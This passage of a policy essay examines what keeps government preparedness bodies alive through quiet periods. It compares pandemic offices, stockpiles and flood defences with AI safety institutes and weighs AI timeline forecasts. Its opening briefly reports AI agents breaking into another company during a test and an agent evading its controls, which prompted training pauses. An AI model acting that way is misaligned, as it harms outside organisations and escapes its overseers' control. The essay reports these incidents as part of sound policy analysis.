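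During a test, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, after another agent had evaded its controls, OpenAI stopped other training and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic, which had disclosed breaches by its own models, also paused some riskier training for several weeks, even though it had removed the promise to do so from its policy.

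These incidents largely meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They were sudden, they harmed identifiable organisations, and the public learned of them soon after the authorities did. The damage was small compared with a hurricane or an epidemic, but the definition also covers events that suggest greater harm to come. Several incidents also occurred within a few months, and if DeLeo and colleagues are right, such a cluster should have more effect than a single event.

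The clearest effect on public spending was in Britain. On 24 October the government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, nearly two years of its existing budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to pressure on governments after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days before the announcement, organisations around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Officials must have been planning the package before the shutdowns, so the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents are a likelier cause. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also listed £165 million for protection against biological threats. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the Budget included £40 million for a new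 unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents.

The US administration responded mainly with pledges and appointments. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* named three other members, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) noted that the group would consult religious organisations and consumers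 as well as companies.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This looks like a large change from Healy and Malhotra's data, in which voters gave presidents no detectable credit for disaster preparedness, but the poll cannot show how many people were voting for protection against a catastrophe. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons, and it asked voters to explain their own choices.

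### How long the responses could last

The responses differ in how easily someone could undo them. The table puts those that are hardest to reverse first.

| Form | Examples | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | State laws on the safety of the most advanced models in California, New York and Illinois | The state's legislature, or Congress by overriding it |
| Budget line | £120 million for the British institute, $10 million a year for the American one | Whoever writes a later budget |
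| Executive order | Voluntary testing before release | This president or the next |
| Voluntary pledge | White House accord, Anthropic's risk reports | Each company |
| Personal appointment | Clayton, Narayan | The president or prime minister, or the appointee by resigning |

Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by the start of December. In June the House science committee approved a bill to put the American centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote the money each year. By September the same committee had approved eleven bills from a wider bipartisan package, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind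 the package, hoped for a vote on a combined bill in December. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

The FRONTIER Act, part of the same effort, would require developers of the most capable models to write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside reviews. Obernolte's original draft would also have overridden state laws on how companies build models. The override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. A federal law could therefore replace the most durable protection now in place. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, has been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

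Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced another bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. It would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release, normally within 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. If the agency did not finish in time, the company could release the model anyway. This would stop officials from blocking a model through delay, but a later government could weaken the compulsory reviews without repealing the law, by leaving the agency short of staff. Congress left a similar gap when it set no minimum staff for the pandemic office.

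Clayton's group could lapse more easily than the others. He already has a full-time job running the intelligence agencies, so AI lacks senior officials who work on it full time, as Randall Larsen found biodefence did. The group has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The report is due about the start of February 2027 if that period began with Trump's announcement. The group is also supposed to examine how companies report breaches and other incidents, which could lead to lasting changes, but only if Congress or an agency acts on the report.

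Such groups can also replace one another quickly. The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force with a memorandum of 13 October, which took over the work of an AI task force the attorney general had announced in January, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). In Congress, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess incidents quickly using members' own contacts. Some Democrats also want a special committee on AI, but several incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their powers.

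Company pledges depend on what rivals and the public expect at the time. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and OpenAI said it would match this. *AI #197*, a newsletter by thezvi, reported that by early December OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. The newsletter also called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, so OpenAI's pauses had not delayed new releases for long. The pauses may still have given the company time to improve its safeguards, their stated purpose.

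A body's legal form is only a rough guide to whether it will last. The pandemic office had a statute but no staff for a year. The British institute has kept its staff and gained funding for three years without a statute. But it has had strong political support for most of that time, and nobody knows what would happen to it under a prime minister who wanted the money for something else.

### Which stage of Downs's cycle this resembles

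The autumn of 2026 looks most like the second of Downs's five stages, when people are alarmed but confident that the problem can be solved quickly. Governments announced new units and task forces within months of the July breach. There are also signs of the third stage, when people consider what they would have to give up to solve the problem. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*, and the administration has avoided any rule that might slow American companies.

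2023 looked like the second stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, with a summit, two new institutes and a large promise of computing power from OpenAI. In 2024 and 2025 the companies broke up teams, and ministers talked more about growth and national security. The return of interest in 2026 could be one of the occasional revivals Downs expected in the final stage, although it is larger than "revival" suggests. Both institutes survived the drop in interest, which fits his view that agencies usually outlast the concern that produced them.

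The comparison is weaker evidence of what caused the changes. Concern rose in 2026, but by then AI systems had become much more capable than in 2023 and had begun to cause real security incidents, so politicians had better reasons to worry. The earlier dip in concern coincided with changes of government in both countries, which may explain it just as well as boredom does.

AI also meets only some of Downs's conditions for the cycle. AI companies and their users benefit from the technology, and incidents have so far directly harmed few people. But many workers fear for their jobs, and AI, unlike smog, gives reporters something new to write about with each generation of models.

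A few years without a serious incident would be the best test of Downs's account. It would be wrong about AI if legislators still funded testing and the American centre had a permanent director and published its findings. Strong evidence for it would be budgets and hearings dwindling even though serious incidents continued. If incidents declined along with budgets and hearings, the result would be harder to interpret, because better safeguards might have reduced the danger. The testing bodies would be among the few able to tell whether they had.

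## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Some preparations lapsed within a few years of the alarm that produced them, while others have lasted for generations. The table compares fourteen of them. One column lists who could end each preparation in practice, which sometimes differs from who could end it in law.

| Preparation | Founding event | Quiet period | Legal form | Source of money | Peacetime user | Organised defenders | Who could end it | What happened |
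|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pandemic office | Ebola, then Covid-19 | About 4 years before Covid-19 | President's choice, statute from 2022 | Yearly budget | None | Few | President | Merged 2018, emptied 2025, partly restaffed 2026 |
| French masks | Pandemic warnings, 2005 | 2010–2020 | Government decision | State | None | None | Health officials | Expired, mostly not replaced |
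| British influenza planning | 2009 pandemic | 2010–2020 | Policy document | Departments' staff time | None | Two ministers, until 2016 | Prime minister | Strategy unrevised, committee lapsed |
| California's mobile hospitals | Fear of avian influenza, 2006 | 14 years | Budget item | One purchase, then yearly upkeep | None | A few legislators | Governor and legislature | Upkeep cut in 2011 |
| Nigeria's polio centres | Rise in polio cases, 2012 | Under 2 years before Ebola | Government programme | Polio campaign | Polio vaccination | Polio staff and partners | Government or donors | Helped stop Ebola, still in use |
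| WHO influenza network | Unclear | Decades | International cooperation | Governments and vaccine companies | Seasonal vaccine | Vaccine companies | Each country, for its own laboratories | In use since 1952 |
| BioShield reserve | Anthrax attacks, 2001 | Since 2001 | Statute | Ten-year reserve | None | A few drug companies | Congress | About 41 per cent diverted |
| BRIC grants | Repeated disasters | Almost none | Statute | Share of relief costs | Varies by project | States, some in Congress | Congress, or FEMA by delay | Cancelled 2025, restored by court |
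| Swedish food stocks | World wars | Since 1945 | Government policy | State budget | Grain trade, in part | None at the end | Government | Sold by 2001 |
| Swedish oil stocks | Oil crisis, 1973–74 | Since the 1970s | Law and international rules | Fuel companies | Fuel trade | None obvious | Parliament, by breaking those rules | Kept |
| Finnish stockpiles | Second World War | Since 1945 | Law | Energy levy | Grain trade | Companies that help with planning | Parliament | Kept, though the levy lost value |
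| Dutch flood defence | Flood of 1953 | Since 1953 | Law with a safety standard | Own taxes and a national fund | Daily water control | Water boards | Parliament | Kept, but behind schedule |
| British and American AI institutes | Concern about AI, 2023 | Under 3 years | No statute | Government budgets | Tests of new models | Few | Prime minister, president | Renamed and moved, still testing |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Concern about AI, 2023 | Under 1 year | Company decision | Promised share of computing power | None | Its own leaders | OpenAI | Dissolved in 2024 |

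### Reading down the columns

Nearly all of the preparations, both those that lasted and those that lapsed, followed a disaster or a scare. Such events help explain why governments start preparing, but not why some of them continue.

The length of the quiet period is also a poor guide to whether preparations last. Obama's pandemic directorate lasted about a year and a half, and California maintained its preparations for about five years, while the Dutch have maintained their sea defences for more than seventy. If preparations decayed steadily as people forgot the last crisis, the oldest ones should be in the worst condition. The timing of several cuts more closely matches the arrival of a new leader or a budget deficit.

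Having a peacetime user matters more. If the WHO network, the Dutch pumps or the Nigerian polio centres stopped work, somebody would notice within months, and all three are still running. Defenders also seem to matter, although Swedish oil survived without any obvious ones. We should be more cautious about this column, because it is easy to call defenders weak once they have lost.

Preparations were most vulnerable where one leader could end them without passing a law. The White House office, British influenza planning and the OpenAI team all lapsed that way. The two AI institutes are similarly vulnerable but have survived so far. Requiring a legislative vote is only a partial safeguard, since Congress voted several times to take money from BioShield.

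### Four explanations

Sweden's experience is consistent with the idea that legal protection preserves preparedness, since the law kept its oil stocks at 90 days of net imports while the government sold its food stocks. The White House pandemic office is an exception. It had no staff in May 2026, even though the U.S. Code section *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* still made its director the president's principal adviser on pandemics. The US Strategic National Stockpile is a similar exception. Murphy (2026) notes in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* that Congress passed the stockpile's authorising law in 2006 and renewed it in 2013 and 2019. The government still did not replace most of the respirators used in 2009.

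What each law requires may explain the difference. Swedish law sets a quantity of oil and Dutch law sets a maximum risk of death, so outsiders can check whether the requirement is met. American law requires a pandemic office but sets no minimum staff for it. A numerical requirement therefore looks stronger than a requirement to have an office, though only the Swedish and Dutch cases support this.

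Finland provides the best evidence for protecting preparedness money, and BioShield provides the clearest evidence against it. Either legislature could have taken the money by passing a law, but only Congress did so on a large scale. BioShield had a big unspent balance when Congress wanted savings, while Finnish leaders still had to consider the threat from Russia. The evidence that a levy can sustain a stockpile through a long quiet period comes mainly from Finland. The Dutch water boards' taxes offer some support, but they also pay for services residents use every day.

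Routine use seems to have protected the budget of the WHO network but not that of the Swedish food stocks. Swedish grain merchants could keep trading without the reserve, whereas vaccine companies depend on the network's advice. Routine use therefore seems to protect a budget only when users can't easily replace what it funds.

The idea that preparedness lasts where a threat stays visible fits the Netherlands, where many people live below sea or river level. It does not fit the BRIC programme, which FEMA cancelled even though the United States has costly disasters almost every year.

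The Finnish and Dutch systems had all four advantages, while the French masks and British influenza planning had none. Swedish oil had three, lacking only a visible threat. But BRIC also had three, and restoring it took a court order. The advantages tend to occur together, so the table can't show how much each one contributes.

### Evidence from larger samples

These cases are not typical, because researchers and journalists pay most attention to conspicuous failures and admired models. An early study of US agencies shows how selection can mislead. Herbert Kaufman looked at 421 agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had ended. He missed agencies that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, so he undercounted closures.

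Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by using the US government's own manual to list agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He found 426, of which 251 had ended by the end of 1997. That is 59 per cent, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article says 62 per cent. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He counted agencies that had only changed their names or moved intact to another department as survivors.

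Lewis then estimated what raised the risk that an agency would end in a given year:

- The risk was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began.
- It was about twice as high when the same party held the presidency and Congress, since an agency's defenders were then less likely to control either.
- It was about two and a half times as high in wartime, when presidents reorganise the government.
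- It was about half as high for agencies created by statute as for those created by executive action.

A switch from one party controlling both branches to the other controlling both more than tripled the risk. These results fit the pattern at the White House pandemic office, where every closing followed a change of party. They also qualify Downs's claim that bodies founded at the height of concern almost always persist, although the staff and functions of closed bodies often moved to a successor. Lewis left out advisory bodies and offices too small for the manual, so his figures may not apply directly to a team of 15 or 20 people.

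Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that agencies lasted longer when they were shielded from the president, for example by fixed terms for their leaders or exemption from the usual White House budget review. He argued that such agencies tend to do what Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to close them. He also cited work by Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell suggesting that formal protections are weaker in two-party parliamentary systems, because a new majority can easily change the law. Politicians there do better to spread a policy's benefits widely and organise the people who receive them. If so, a statute would protect the British AI institute less than the American one.

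Studies from other countries agree more about the effect of political turnover than about the effect of a legal basis. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve studies of why public bodies survive. Six of the eight that tested political turnover found that it shortened public bodies' lives. Of the six that tested a legal basis, three found that it helped bodies survive and three found no effect. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) studied bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that independence from the president was a liability in their first six years but a protection later.

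Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that US agencies were less likely to be closed when the government had a deficit, because closing an agency costs money at first. California's 2011 decision is compatible with this finding, because the state cut the mobile hospitals' upkeep but kept the agency that looked after them. A government in deficit may therefore keep an agency while cutting the equipment that made it useful.

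Whether an organisation counts as having ended also depends on the definition used. Some of the studies that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed treat a new name as the end of an organisation. The British AI institute would have ended in February 2025 under that definition, although its staff carried on testing models. The empty White House office would have survived 2025 under Lewis's definition and under Peters and Hogwood's.

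### A check from pension politics

The political scientist Alan Jacobs studied pensions, so his account of long-term policy offers an independent check on these cases. *Governing for the Long Term* (Jacobs, 2011) compares four countries and describes three obstacles to paying now for a later benefit. Voters may punish the politicians who impose the cost, leaders may doubt that the benefit will arrive, and organised groups may prefer to make somebody else pay. *Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014) draws on these obstacles to argue that governments are most likely to invest when they are fairly safe from punishment by voters, confident of the return, and able to offer powerful groups an acceptable bargain.

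Electoral safety alone does not lead politicians to impose costs now for later benefits. In *The Politics of When* (2008), Jacobs compared the British pension reform of 1986 with the American reforms of 1977 and 1983. Margaret Thatcher had a large majority and a divided opposition, but she mostly postponed the sacrifice by cutting future pensions. American politicians were less secure, yet the 1977 reform quickly raised taxes to build up a surplus, at a cost that reached more than 0.4 per cent of GDP a year. Jacobs attributed this to the spread of power in Washington, where groups could block attempts to shift the burden onto them, so those who wanted secure pensions had to help pay.

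His account fits much of the table:

- Safety from voters: Finland's levy was too small to anger many people. But the White House office was cheap too, and presidents closed it anyway, which supports Jacobs's view that safety alone does not produce investment.
- Confidence in the return: Dutch engineers can estimate how many deaths a stronger dike will prevent. French officials doubted that the public needed masks, and British planners thought nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading.
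- Organised groups: when Congress cut the Prevention Fund to protect Medicare's payments to doctors, the doctors had organisations to defend their income, but the people whom prevention would have helped years later did not.

Pensions are an easier problem in two ways, however. Governments know that people will grow old, whereas a stockpile may never be needed. Pension rules also stay in force if nobody acts, so spreading power among many people can protect them from repeal. It can't protect a stockpile from neglect, because a stockpile has to be maintained.

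### Survival and usefulness

An organisation can last for decades and still fail when people need it. Dutch water boards were some seven centuries old when the dikes broke in 1953, and Britain's influenza strategy was still in force when Covid-19 exposed its gaps. Loyalty may keep an organisation going regardless of how well it works. In *Guardians of Public Value* (2020), Boin, Fahy and 't Hart describe institutions as organisations people value so much that they can hardly imagine life without them.

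Closures also differ in how much of an organisation's ability to do its job survives. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they ended two science agencies in the Interior Department. According to Lewis, the Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions, whereas most of the National Biological Service's people and work moved to the US Geological Survey.

Short-lived bodies can also leave trained people behind, such as Kenneth Bernard and Rachel Idowu, who both later returned to the White House. This evidence is weak because it covers only two people who happened to be available, and nobody has counted the former officials who did not return. The evidence that capacity built for one disease can help against another is stronger, but it comes mainly from Nigeria.

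Several of the preparations that lasted have not faced the emergency they were built for. Finland's grain reserve has not had to feed the country through a blockade since the Second World War, so its record is good evidence that the reserve can last but much weaker evidence that it would work. In a quiet period, governments can find out whether preparations work only through inspections and exercises. Dutch dike assessments and Exercise Cygnus both revealed serious weaknesses before a disaster, but only the Dutch assessments oblige anyone to start repairs.

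## How preparation for a possibly distant intelligence explosion could be sustained

People preparing for an intelligence explosion don't know whether they have two years or fifty. One response is to put off most of the work, on the grounds that later AI systems could do it better.

### The case for starting early

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue against waiting to prepare, because they think AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that the amount of research AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability becomes ten times as efficient each year and the computing power available for it grows 2.5 times. If AI systems one day do as much research as people and both trends continue, the combined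 effort would rise about 13-fold in the following year ((1.04 + 25)/2). They expect slower progress in fields that depend on long experiments, such as drug development, and the trends may not last that long.

Governments would not speed up to match the pace of an intelligence explosion. If the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had moved ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

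MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we need to work now on more than making AI systems do what people intend. A sceptic could reply that such systems can solve every other problem, and that nothing else will matter if we fail to build them. They answer that some dangers would arrive before AI was capable enough to help with them. For example, a leader could use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control the more capable systems that came later.

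Some work takes years however capable AI becomes. Countries negotiate treaties slowly, officials serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn a subject. Early rules also tend to last. The last major agreement on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years, and the norms countries are now setting for autonomous weapons could also last.

Another argument is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting them all. Once one was clearly ahead, it would have no reason to share. This argument is weaker than the others because the winner could break the agreement, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such promises are hard to make credible.

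The argument from delay has the best support in the history of preparedness. For example, Sweden decided in 2015 to rebuild its civil defence but still had no emergency food stocks at the start of 2024.

### The case for waiting

MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave some work for later. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand today will soon look like wasted effort. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, though they would like a few people to study it.

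Another argument for waiting is that early work may focus on the wrong threat, as British pandemic planning did when it concentrated on influenza. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the next century's main challenges. Early rules may also last for decades, along with any mistakes in them.

Whether to prepare now or wait depends largely on how much time there will be later. Suppose a preparatory measure costs $10 million today and has an even chance of fitting the problem that eventually arrives, in which case it is worth $100 million. Its expected net value is $40 million. Suppose also that waiting would make the problem clear and let AI help cut the cost to $1 million, but might leave too little time to act. Waiting is then better only if the chance of having enough time is above about 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but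 they illustrate why waiting can be reasonable for people who expect a slow transition but not for those who expect a sudden one.

Waiting makes most sense for detailed technical answers and less sense for trained staff, legal rights to information from companies, and agreement on who decides what in an emergency, because these take years to put in place and would be useful in many futures.

### How far apart the forecasts are

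The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is at the fast end of the range of forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

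Their main new evidence came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people still directed the research.

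This evidence is important but hard to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

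Lifland and colleagues admitted that their most aggressive model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November at less than 4 per cent. They published quickly, warned of possible errors and called for a pause in development. A forecast that changed this much after one report could change again after the next.

A much larger panel gave forecasts at the slow end of the range. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. To meet the study's demanding definition of AGI, a commercial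 system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The 2050 estimate applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the answers gives a rough overall chance of AGI of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065.

The two forecasts are also for different milestones. AI could replace the researchers at one company years before it beat most professionals in every office job at a reasonable price. But even the AI Futures Project's forecast for white-collar work is decades earlier than the panel's median, so the different milestones explain only part of the gap.

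The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report, and some of its short-term forecasts already look too slow. The median expert expected that by the end of the year a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had predicted the slowest progress, while company leaders had predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. This is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but 18 months of benchmark results are weak evidence of how long the last and hardest tasks will take.

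Asking more experts won't soon settle when an intelligence explosion might happen. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even someone who knew which expert to trust would face a wide range of dates.

### What a long wait does to survival

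A body that would easily last two years may not last 25. If its chance of closure is *c* every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *c*)^*n*. The table uses three illustrative rates.

| Years until the body is needed | 10 per cent a year | 4 per cent a year | 2 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 per cent | 92 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 13 | 25 per cent | 59 per cent | 77 per cent |
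| 25 | 7 per cent | 36 per cent | 60 per cent |

The middle rate has some basis in history. Lewis found that 59 per cent of the US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by 1997. If the government created them at an even pace and their risk of closure stayed constant, about 4 per cent of those still open closed each year. Closures actually cluster around changes in the party in power, and an agency that survives may still have lost its staff.

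Cutting a body's yearly risk of closure from 10 to 2 per cent raises its chance of surviving two years by 15 percentage points, and its chance of surviving 25 years by 53 points. A government should therefore worry most about how quickly the body can start work and how good it is if the AI Futures Project is right, but the body's legal form and funding matter much more if the expert panel is right.

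To prepare for either an early or a late intelligence explosion, a government can set up a body by executive decision within months, as Britain and the United States did in 2023, and then ask the legislature to make it permanent. If the government waited for a law before setting up the body, the country could have nothing in place if the explosion came early. Without a law, the body would last only as long as each later government chose to keep it.

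### Why AI is harder to plan for than floods or pandemics

Unlike floods and influenza, an intelligence explosion has no historical record, so every estimate of its yearly chance depends on contested arguments about technology. The threat also changes quickly, so a test designed for today's AI models may be worthless in two years, whereas a dike built for the North Sea will still be useful in thirty.

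The companies that create the risk are rich and have an interest in how governments respond. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to disable its newest models temporarily, and the government made OpenAI change a model before release. Both companies called this excessive. Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reported in July that officials were considering an independent regulator, partly because technology leaders had complained about such ad hoc decisions. Because a predictable regulator suits the companies, they can be useful defenders of a testing body, but they also have reason to keep it weak.

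Foreign competition adds a pressure that flood defence never faces. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model that month, Trump's adviser David Sacks suggested that America was "tying itself in knots". Political support for AI safety could therefore collapse when a rival makes progress, even if the danger is growing.

There may also be no quiet years in which officials could forget, if progress keeps accelerating and AI agents keep causing security incidents. Officials would then be more likely to get used to each step because none seems large. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing beforehand on a "trigger point" that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers.

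A trigger is useful only if people agree on how to measure it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR thought the company's models were improving about twice as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and faster individual work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. But a company that wanted to deny reaching a trigger could choose whichever measure suited it.

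### When a predicted date passes

The AI Futures Project's record shows how a date can cause trouble. Early in 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027. By December its model's central date for an "Automated Coder" was May 2031. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the forecasters judged that progress had run at about two thirds of the pace they had expected, and moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032.

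Then the forecast dates moved earlier. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's best-known forecaster, had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made small changes and said they felt somewhat more confident. The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 followed less than three months later.

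Forecasters should change their minds when evidence changes, and these ones published their reasons each time, but someone who reads only headlines will have seen the forecast move from 2027 to the early 2030s and back to 2027. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, 一色 (2026), the editor of a Japanese technology site, wrote that the original forecast had seemed close to fortune-telling, although he still thought the later version a useful thought experiment. That is one reader's reaction, and nobody seems to have measured how the revisions affected politicians. The research on tornado warnings suggests that false alarms do real but modest damage.

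The latest forecast's condition could make things worse. If companies slow down and nothing happens in 2027, the forecasters can fairly say that their condition was not met, but critics will see that as an excuse.

A warning about AGI can stay credible even if AGI arrives late, as long as it gives probabilities for several dates instead of predicting a single year. An official who relied on the expert panel could say that AGI has roughly a one in five chance of arriving by 2039, and that preparation takes long enough to justify starting now. If AGI hadn't arrived by 2039, nobody could fairly call the warning a false alarm, because the official had said that outcome was more likely.

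It also helps to say beforehand how much a quiet period would change the estimate. Suppose an official thinks that the fast and slow views are equally likely to be right. On the fast view there is an 80 per cent chance of an automated researcher within three years, and on the slow view 5 per cent. If three years pass without one, the chance that the fast view was right falls from 50 to about 17 per cent (0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95)). That would be a good reason to drop measures that make sense only if the event is imminent, but not to close a body meant to last decades, because an arrival within three years was unlikely on the slow view anyway.

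Officials can also justify a testing body by pointing to what it finds today. A security flaw in a current model is a reason to keep testing, whether or not an intelligence explosion ever happens.

### A testing body with a minimum staff

An administration could empty the White House pandemic office because the law set no minimum staff. A law for an AI testing body could require a minimum number of technical staff, name the official who takes over when the director's post is vacant, and set dates for public reports, all of which outsiders could check.

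Congress has considered weaker versions. A draft bill of June 2026 would have established the American testing centre in law and authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That annual sum is ten times the centre's current budget and comparable to what Britain spends on an institute with more than 100 technical staff. Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's two main sponsors, argued that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

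Senators from both parties introduced a similar bill in February 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, a Senate committee had approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, which suggests that the idea faces little open opposition but that few people are willing to spend time on it. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes that Congress go further and create a new expert agency that would also cover competition and data protection. A broader agency would have more everyday work and more defenders, but it would also have more opponents and would probably take longer to set up.

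Congress could undermine any of these laws by authorising money and then not appropriating it. A president could fill the posts with people who can't test a model, or assign the centre other work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported putting the centre into law but wanted it to concentrate on standards. A minimum staff requirement also obliges the government to keep paying people even if the danger shrinks. A law can't make good engineers apply, and Mint noted that many of the British institute's staff took a pay cut to join.

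### A levy on AI developers

Finland funded its stockpiles through an energy levy, so their funding did not have to be won again in every budget. New York has now passed a similar arrangement for AI. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. Large developers must pay assessments to cover the office's administrative costs, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill. Each company pays a proportional share, and the office must publish yearly reports on AI safety from 2028, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

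The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A levy would be a small expense for companies of that size. If Congress raised $100 million a year from five companies with revenues of $5 billion each, the levy would take 0.4 per cent of their revenue.

New York's charges should hold their value better than Finland's levy did, because they cover an office's costs and should rise with them. But legislators could still keep the office's budget low, which would please the companies that pay for it. They could also give the office other jobs and use the charges to replace ordinary spending, as Congress did with the Prevention Fund. A federal law that overrode New York's act might end the charges.

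The main objection is that a regulator may become too close to the companies that fund it. Compulsory, proportional charges reduce this danger because no company can threaten to stop paying. Voluntary contributions would be much worse. The office would also depend on a handful of companies, and would struggle if one of them failed or moved its business.

### Evaluators with daily work

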